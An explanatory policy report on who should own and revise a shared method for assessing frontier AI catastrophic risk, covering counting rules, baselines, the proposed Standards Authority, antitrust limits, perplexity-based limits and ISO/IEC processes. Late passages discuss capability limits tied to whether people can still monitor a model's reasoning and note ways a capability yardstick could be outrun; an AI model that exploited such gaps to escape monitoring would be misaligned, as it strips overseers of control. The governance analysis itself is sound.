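# Who should own and update a shared method for assessing frontier AI risk

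## What is a shared risk method, and what does its owner do?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, the companies that train them, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The abilities that make these models useful to a chemist or a programmer could also help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Existing standards offer limited help with these risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI-specific risk standards address narrow systems and predate frontier AI.

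Catastrophic risk refers to the worst possible harms, but developers disagree on how severe a harm must be to count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, sets a lower threshold of severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. A cyber attack that caused $50 billion in damage would meet the Forum's definition but might well not meet Anthropic's.

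Each developer manages these risks under a safety framework, its own published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed. Most frameworks have an if-then form, in which the developer names a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or review, and tests its models against it. Other elements vary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, found that twelve policies assign accountability and provide for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting development. The frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

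*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that this diversity helped companies experiment but made it hard to see the overall level of risk, or how much each developer contributes to it. A shared method would address that problem. It is one set of scenarios, measures, calculation rules and reporting rules that several developers use to assess risk. It needs a custodian, which is the body that publishes, interprets and revises it.

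### The parts of a method

A method begins with scenarios, which specify who tries to do what, with which resources, and how a model might help. Developers build them through threat modeling, which the Forum describes as mapping the pathways from a model to a severe outcome. Risks that no scenario covers go unmeasured. The choice of actor matters a great deal, because a model could be dangerous in the hands of a low-skilled group that wants a known chemical weapon but useless to experts who want a new biological one.

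Capability measures come next. They specify which abilities to test for each scenario and how hard testers must try to draw them out, because two developers who run the same test with different effort will get different scores. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, calls for testers to add appropriate software tools and computing power, so that results reflect the systems people will probably build with the model.

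The third part is the rule that turns test results into a risk estimate. A test might show that a model helps novices finish a laboratory task more often. To estimate the expected harm, an assessor also needs the number of people who would try, their chance of success, the effect of the developer's safeguards and the damage from each success. Most developers do not take this step. Caputo and colleagues note that companies have relied on capability tests because they are relatively simple and avoid the uncertainty of estimating likelihood and severity. The Forum concedes that the numbers that do exist often come from consulting experts, because historical data is lacking. A shared method would therefore need a rule for combining expert judgements as well as test scores, and might have to use a qualitative rating for some scenarios.

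Evidence requirements set out what a developer must show before anyone accepts the estimate. They specify how recent the tests must be, who may run them, and whether to assume higher or lower risk when results are ambiguous. Some developers ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

The last part is the reporting format. If one developer reports a probability per year and another reports that risk is "low", readers cannot compare the two, however careful the work behind each. The format also governs what a developer may redact. Anthropic, for instance, discloses the existence of every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each.

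### What the method leaves out

The method estimates risk, which is then compared with the risk tolerance, the level of risk judged acceptable. Ordinary risk management keeps these steps separate. Ziosi and colleagues describe a risk analysis stage for working out likelihood and consequences, and a later risk evaluation stage for deciding whether the result is acceptable.

In nuclear power, measuring risk is separate from deciding how much to allow. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the US regulator requires operators to demonstrate a risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France sets a stricter limit for reactor failure, but engineers in both countries can express the risk in the same unit. Caputo and colleagues observe that, in the absence of regulation, AI companies currently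 set the acceptable level of risk themselves, although the question is political.

Current safety frameworks tend to combine measuring risk with deciding how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind, for example, deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of its capability thresholds. These thresholds therefore include a value judgement about how much risk to tolerate, even though they look like technical measures. A custodian that adopted them would also adopt those judgements, probably without a public mandate to make them.

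The tests are also separate from the method. A test might be a set of questions or a simulated computer network for a model to attack. The method determines which tests count, how to run them and what their scores imply. Tests quickly stop being useful because models improve until they get everything right and scores no longer distinguish one model from another. A custodian can then replace a test without changing the scenarios or the calculation rule, provided it can show how the old and new scores relate.

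### How current frameworks differ

The companies' frameworks differ most visibly in the risks they cover. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. OpenAI had a persuasion category in its first framework but removed it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's reason, that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria for severe harm, and finds it unconvincing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU,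 includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore uses two lists of risks, its own and one shaped by the law. Anthropic's table of capability thresholds has no separate entry for cyber attacks, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI both track.

Triggers differ even where the categories match. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, describes what a model can do. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had met this threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every stage. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on consequences, and a model crosses it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. An assessor needs a demanding set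 of hacking tests to apply either trigger, but for Google DeepMind's must also judge how many attackers there are and how well their targets would cope.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set different thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind's is met if a model could replace any team of its researchers who work on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A model that did the work at three times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's.

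For evidence, Anthropic relies more on argument than on fixed tests. It holds that nobody can yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong case that risk is contained. It publishes a risk report every three to six months covering threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to give warning before a model reaches the critical level, and adds a safety case once a model reaches that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites both tests and expert opinion as grounds for the company's conclusion, on 6 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

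Anthropic acknowledges that an approach built on argument has a weakness, because developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. Its preferred remedy is to have third parties judge the arguments of all the relevant developers.

### How a counting rule can decide the verdict

Differences in the calculation rule are harder to spot than differences in categories, and they can matter more. In an invented example, people make 50 attempts a year at some harmful act, and 1.0% of the attempts succeed without AI. Once they all use a new model, 1.2% succeed. The risk tolerance is 0.2 successes a year.

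| Counting rule | Calculation | Successes a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk only | 50 × (1.2% − 1.0%) | 0.1 | Pass |
| All AI-assisted successes | 50 × 1.2% | 0.6 | Fail |

The test results are the same in both rows, and so is the tolerance. Whoever sets the counting rule can decide the verdict.

Either rule could be chosen in good faith. The case for the first is that 0.5 successes a year would happen anyway, so withholding the model would prevent only the remaining 0.1. The second rule would fail even a model that gave no help, since 0.5 is already above the tolerance. But the first rule depends on the 1.0% success rate without AI, which nobody can observe directly. If the true rate were 0.7%, the added risk would be 0.25 and the model would fail. Settling the matter by experiment would be expensive, because by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, telling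 1.0% from 1.2% with conventional confidence takes about 43,000 trials in each group. In practice experts would estimate the baseline, so the method would have to name the experts or the procedure for choosing them.

The two rules would give the same result if the body that set the tolerance knew which one applied, because a limit of 0.2 on added successes is the same as a limit of 0.7 on all successes. A problem arises when one body sets the tolerance and another later changes the rule, because the same number then allows a different amount of risk.

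Developers already make a similar choice when they pick a baseline. Google DeepMind measures additional harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's comparison is a world with only the best models of 2023. According to the Forum, Meta looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not already produce. A new model that only matched its rivals could therefore exceed Google DeepMind's threshold while staying well below Meta's.

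A baseline that moves with the market has a known flaw, which the Forum calls "risk creep". In the invented example, suppose that assessors compare each new model only with its predecessor, and that each raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Every release adds 0.1 successes a year, which is within the tolerance, so it passes. After three releases, the total is 0.3 above the level without AI, which exceeds the tolerance even though every model passed. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it can penalize a careful developer whose competitors have already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

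Some developers use both kinds of comparison. Google DeepMind takes other companies' public models into account when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic reports absolute risk. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the company requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question and thinks common practice across the industry would help.

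### The custodian's jobs

The owner of a shared method has seven jobs: drafting the method (including the counting rule), interpreting it, revising it, keeping secret test material, settling disputes, approving verifiers and licensing the text. At present each developer does most of this for itself.

Interpretation matters because it can move a threshold without changing the policy's wording. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides what counts as significant.

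Revising a shared method requires change control, meaning rules on who may alter the method, on what evidence, how fast and with what review. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's framework, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions since May 2024. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising its framework, after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. A custodian would have to replace these separate revision schedules with one.

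Some test material has to stay secret, either because a model could learn published answers in training or because the questions contain dangerous information. The custodian stores it, controls who sees it and replaces whatever leaks.

An independent verifier is an outside organization that checks a developer's assessment against the method. Whoever approves verifiers must judge their competence and independence. Anthropic now selects its own external reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and excludes any organization with a financial interest in the company. It calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it. When a verifier and a developer disagree, for instance over whether the testers tried hard enough, someone has to settle the dispute and record the reasons, so that the next developer gets the same answer.

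The license sets who may copy, translate or adapt the text, and at what price. It also gives the custodian some leverage over developers, because it can forbid them from claiming to follow the method after dropping a scenario they find awkward.

### Four candidates and three tests

Developers could own the method through a joint body such as the Forum. They could also use a self-regulatory organization, a private body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its members, with or without a government supervisor. A formal standards organization, such as ISO internationally or CEN-CENELEC in Europe, could adopt the method by consensus and ballot, as it does other standards. An AI safety institute, meaning a government body that tests AI models and develops ways of testing them, whatever its current official name, could add ownership to its present work. Independent researchers could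 own the method through a non-profit or a university, and some already do related work, such as METR's comparisons or the non-profit SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks.

Three tests help to compare them. The first is resistance to capture. Capture is the gradual shift of a rule or method towards the interests of a group it is meant to constrain, or of another narrow group. A custodian resists capture to the extent that no such group can choose the scenarios, the counting rule or the verifiers by itself. A group can capture a method without controlling it outright, since a long series of small interpretations in its favour would have the same effect.

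Speed of revision is the time between good evidence that part of the method is out of date and the use of a corrected version. OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra to confirming it. A custodian that took two years to add a scenario would miss several generations of models. Fast revisions still need review, because the power to change a rule quickly can also be used to weaken it.

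Substantive adoption means that developers use the method in real training and release decisions, rather than only signing up to it or publishing reports under it. A developer that fills in the shared report after fixing a release date has completed the paperwork without using the method to decide when to release. Better evidence of adoption would be a release the developer delayed, or a training run it changed, because of a result under the method.

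## Should the developers own it together?

The leading developers already have a joint body that could take on the work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it and supply its board. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. That year the Forum also published a series of technical reports on risk categories and thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and outside assessment.

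None of these documents is a shared method. The reports describe what members do and suggest good practice, but each company still chooses its own scenarios, thresholds, baseline and evidence, and decides whether the result is acceptable. Under the information-sharing agreement, a developer can learn from a rival about a new way around its safeguards and fix the weakness, but it doesn't learn how much the weakness had raised the risk.

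After three years of regular contact, the companies therefore have a good account of where their methods differ but little agreement on which one to use. This is probably partly because the members never gave the Forum power to bind them. In 2026 they began to discuss a body that might have more power to do so.

### From the Forum to a Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes rules for American brokers under a federal supervisor. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need scarce experts and large amounts of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish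 their models for anyone to download and modify.

The body would write assessment protocols and run national security tests with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. It would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass it before they could be deployed in the United States. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first and replacing those that have become too easy for models. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body should eventually build its own secret tests.

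This plan covers several of a custodian's jobs, including drafting and revising the method and holding the secret tests, but it offers less on interpretation and disputes. It also merges the method with the risk tolerance, because the same body would write the protocol and set the pass mark, though federal oversight would give its choice of pass mark some public authority.

The companies' next plan dropped the oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), published on 24 September, reported that the three planned to launch a standards body on their own by the end of the year or early in 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had said on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*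 (2026).

The developers had wanted a federal supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the change of plan to a draft White House executive order that failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

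According to 李, the Authority would have four main functions:

- supporting tests by outside organizations before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the promises they have already made voluntarily
- certifying auditors.

The Authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Its reported functions do not include setting a common rule for calculating risk. It could therefore perform all of them while one developer still counted only added risk and another counted every AI-assisted success.

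The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add testing beyond CAISI's, but they had not worked out how to divide the work or avoid duplication. Stan notes that the enforcement powers were also undefined. 李 gives no budget or source of funding, although a body that depended on three companies for its yearly income would find it hard to rule against them.

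The people under consideration for chief executive or chair came from both sides of American politics. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for science adviser were Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The companies had not yet formally approached some of these people.

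Both possible science advisers know the subject well, but each has a tie that the Authority would have to manage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), names METR as an example of the outside evaluators who should work inside AI companies. If Barnes advised the Authority while still running METR, she would help set the terms on which the Authority certifies organizations like her own. Christiano would advise on rules that apply to OpenAI.

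It is unclear whether the Authority had started work by December 2026. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but the report is unconfirmed and fits poorly with later statements. On 30 November, OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Two days later, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA-style body among the ideas that policymakers and pundits had floated. Neither statement rules out a quiet start, but together they suggest that the Authority was still a plan. The companies' own target of early 2027 had not yet passed.

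### What developers would bring, and what they would want

Developers have most of what the work requires. Their staff can study a model during training, run it without its safeguards and see abilities that outsiders have not yet been able to test. They employ many of the people who know how to draw out those abilities. They can also afford the computing power, which is important if the working group's doubts about CAISI are right.

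Speed is a more doubtful advantage. A single developer can revise its rules quickly, but rivals that need each other's consent are slower. The Forum has not settled the baseline question, and the Standards Authority had no confirmed launch more than four months after Hassabis published his essay. The owners could update the method quarterly only if they let a permanent staff change tests without every member's approval.

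Joint ownership does provide one check, because competitors watch each other. If OpenAI proposed a cyber scenario that happened to suit its own models, Google's experts would have the knowledge and the motive to object. That check fails when a lenient rule would help every developer. For example, no developer would gain by insisting that everyone count all AI-assisted successes, or by challenging a generous assumption about how well safeguards work. A custodian owned by the developers would probably be better at treating companies fairly than at being cautious on the public's behalf.

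In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection about self-interest applies even if a company's experts sincerely favour a rule, since they could still find it easier to believe in because it protects the next release.

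The other main objection is that joint ownership would leave some developers out. 李 reports that the organizers did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, although the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. These companies would then have to meet a standard that their competitors had written. Some people in the industry feared that the standard would become a barrier to entry.

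Developers that own the method together could favor their own models through the weight they give each safeguard. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and suspend accounts, but it can do neither once it has published the model for download. A method that gives a lot of credit for account monitoring would rate open models as riskier than closed models with identical abilities. That rating might be correct, since the missing safeguard is a real difference. But a group that sells access to closed models would profit from it, so outsiders would have reason to check how the group had chosen the weights. The board seats that Hassabis proposes for open-source representatives would help if they came with votes on the method. The Authority's organizers had not settled its membership rules.

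Also in 李's account, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating an institution, whether or not it can solve the problem. The Authority's critics could fairly ask what it would do that the Forum's members could not already have agreed to do.

### Where antitrust law sets limits

Joint ownership also brings a legal problem that a government owner would largely avoid. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and a jointly owned method requires competitors to agree. The issue became public in September, when Amodei called on AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He conceded that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

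He asked in particular for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called this the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation. He argued that a small group with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under a waiver. He came close to accusing them of forming a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit output or keep others out.

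Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, was also hostile. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He described this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

OpenAI distanced itself from the request. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. This does not quite contradict Amodei, because a conversation about safety is legally different from an agreement to slow down. The wider request still stands. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators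 about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree about. Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* starts from a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. In it, the FTC and the Department of Justice considered that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies left out prices, output, costs and strategic plans. Reports of AI incidents, model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques seem similar to this threat information. Discussions of model capabilities,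 training investment, technical standards, deployment conditions and release dates are riskier because they concern what each company will sell and when. Agreeing to slow down together is riskier still, although any company may slow down by itself.

A shared method would contain material from both ends of this range. Common scenarios and incident formats would be close to the information-sharing that the agencies already accept. A common calculation rule is probably defensible too, as long as each developer decides for itself whether to release a model after seeing the result. If the members also agree that nobody will release a model above a certain score, or that everyone will wait 60 days, they have jointly limited output. So the parts of a method with the least legal risk also restrain developers least. The method would be easier to defend in court if the joint body didn't set the risk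 tolerance, but some other body would then have to set it.

Certification could also exclude small developers. If large customers began to demand the Authority's certificate, a small developer that could not get access to the secret tests or afford an approved auditor would lose sales, however safe its model was. Mondaq therefore advises companies to check whether their arrangements exclude others, as well as to define the collaboration narrowly and keep their commercial decisions independent.

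A safety motive does not necessarily protect cooperation between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its defence that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. One specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that agencies may weigh a loss of competition against a gain in safety. Others thought the ordinary "rule of reason", under which courts examine an agreement's actual effects on competition, could deal with legitimate cooperation. Most contributors rejected a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and quotes the specialists anonymously, so *AI & Antitrust* is better evidence of the arguments than of how many specialists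 hold each view.

Without an exemption, a group of companies can still describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. A letter would not stop state governments or private litigants from suing. But requesting one would require the companies to write down what the Authority may and may not decide, which would also be useful to everyone else.

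### How far the three leaders agree

Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all support common standards, but they would put different bodies in charge.

| Proposal | Who would set the rules | Who would test models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body with federal oversight | That body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | Yes, once the protocol has proved reliable |
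| Amodei | Congress, with a federal agency as the model | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Yes, under government authority |
| OpenAI | Developers working together, with no owner named | Not specified | Developers must show adequate safeguards at each threshold, with no enforcer named |

Amodei's preference for a public body predates the Standards Authority. In June he argued that regulation should be modeled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models, like airliners, would undergo technical tests and audits, and any that failed to meet high safety standards could not stay on the market. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give industry some say in the details. Each developer would engage at least one qualified outside evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports, and governments and industry would together set the standards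 for evaluators.

Amodei (2026) returned to legislation in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five elements: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a link between the growth of capabilities and progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

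Anthropic is therefore helping to plan an industry body while its chief executive asks for a public one. The two efforts are compatible if the Authority writes technical standards that an agency later adopts and enforces, but they would conflict if Congress treated the Authority as a reason not to act. Amodei seems alert to this risk. According to InfoCom, he welcomed voluntary efforts but warned that a single company's retreat from its promises could endanger the public.

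OpenAI's position is less clear. It published a governance framework in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found its priorities uneven. The framework specified preemption, under which federal law would override state law, much more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess developers. Those last three are the parts a custodian would own. In November OpenAI made a concrete proposal about measurement but still did not name an owner.

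### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits that none would cross. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The higher the probability it gives the tokens that actually follow, the lower its perplexity.

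The published figures are log-perplexities. Each is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token across the whole text, with the sign reversed. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists the main values, and the last column below converts each into the typical probability it implies.

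| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences on this scale went with large differences in what the models could do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), Pachocki regards perplexity as the most stable way to follow progress because tests of particular tasks soon become obsolete. Using perplexity would spare a custodian some of the work of replacing benchmarks that every model can pass.

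The custodian would still have most of its other work to do. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Other developers test on different text, and a model will predict repetitive code more easily than original prose, so a limit of 0.75 would mean something different at each company. A fair comparison would need one secret collection of text that no developer had used in training. The body that chose it would have influence over the results, since a set of mostly code could favour one company's models and a set of scientific papers another's. Developers also divide text into tokens in different ways, so the custodian would have to average over characters or some other common unit.

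A deeper weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the agreed limit while its model became better at attacking computer networks. A perplexity score also doesn't supply the other inputs to a risk estimate, such as the strength of a model's safeguards. Developers might all use it as a trigger for a full assessment, but the assessment would still need scenarios and a calculation rule.

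The essay also did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Developers would have to stop at that limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached some milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal did not define the milestone or say how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman endorsed the idea, but Infobae found no signed agreement and no public reply from another lab.

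OpenAI put forward its own version on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI recommends basing those thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which sensibly separates risk tolerance from measurement. It also accepts that interpreting the standards will take judgement, but does not propose whose judgement should prevail when a developer and its rivals disagree about whether a model has passed.

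## Should a formal standards organization own it?

Formal standards organizations can already settle arguments between rivals by putting a text to a vote of countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC also have a joint AI committee. Frontier developers are familiar with these organizations. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 among the many standards groups the company takes part in.

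A vote of countries would give a shared method more authority than an agreement among three companies. It would also take much longer.

### How a standard is made

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and each country has one vote. Experts nominated by these bodies write the drafts in working groups, and the experts' employers, often companies, usually pay for their time and travel. ISO and IEC get money from the national bodies' subscriptions and from selling the finished documents.

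The two organizations' joint rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, lays down the stages.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start, and at least four or five countries must supply experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | Depends on the project's overall deadline |
| Committee draft | Committee members send comments and the experts revise | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
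| Enquiry draft | All national members may vote and comment | 12 weeks, plus time for translation |
| Final draft | National members vote yes or no | 8 weeks in ISO, 6 in IEC |

An ISO committee chooses a deadline of 18, 24 or 36 months from a project's approval to publication. Under ISO's time limits, the ballots and a single round of comments take 40 to 48 weeks, not counting the time experts spend writing and revising. The committee can save time by skipping the committee draft, and also the final vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes.

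A draft passes an enquiry or final vote if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If 30 countries voted, eight could therefore block it. ISO and IEC also expect consensus, which they define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so committees often spend months on an objection they could outvote.

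CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps, with a 12-week enquiry and an 8-week final vote, but they give larger countries more weight. Their members must also adopt each European standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

Standards are then reviewed periodically. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual interval as five years for ISO and three to twelve for IEC. A method that won approval in January 2027 on the 24-month track would be published in January 2029 and would start its first regular review in 2034. A committee may begin a revision earlier, but the revision has to go through most of the same stages. By comparison, Anthropic has issued five versions of its own framework in 2026.

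### What the existing AI standards require

SC 42 has published two closely related standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers management systems and requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, audit its own work and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor can then certify the company.

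ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk, adapted from ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000. It advises a company to decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of risk, keep its measurements consistent, and account for risks that occur together or in sequence. A shared method would have to answer the same questions, which ISO/IEC 23894 leaves to each company.

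In the invented example of 50 attempts a year, the counting rule alone decided whether a model passed. Two developers that chose different rules could both follow ISO/IEC 23894 and hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditor would check that each developer had a procedure, followed it, kept records and had the right manager approve the result. The standard would give the auditor no grounds to reject either rule, or to ask whether 1.0% was a good estimate of the success rate without AI.

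Management-system standards are general by design. The same text has to suit a bank, a hospital and a software firm, so it can't include an estimate of how many people might try to build a biological weapon. A developer could use ISO/IEC 42001 to run its risk department well, but the department would still need a method for assessing risk.

### What the Oxford comparison found

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the main risk management standards, including those for medical devices. Its criticisms of the standards are more persuasive because some of its authors work for standards organizations and might be expected to favour the standards.

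The companies' frameworks were weakest at translating test results into levels of risk. Their thresholds described capabilities, often without saying how those related to the likelihood or severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether similarly named tiers meant similar levels of risk across subjects such as weapons and automated AI research. Aviation, by contrast, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

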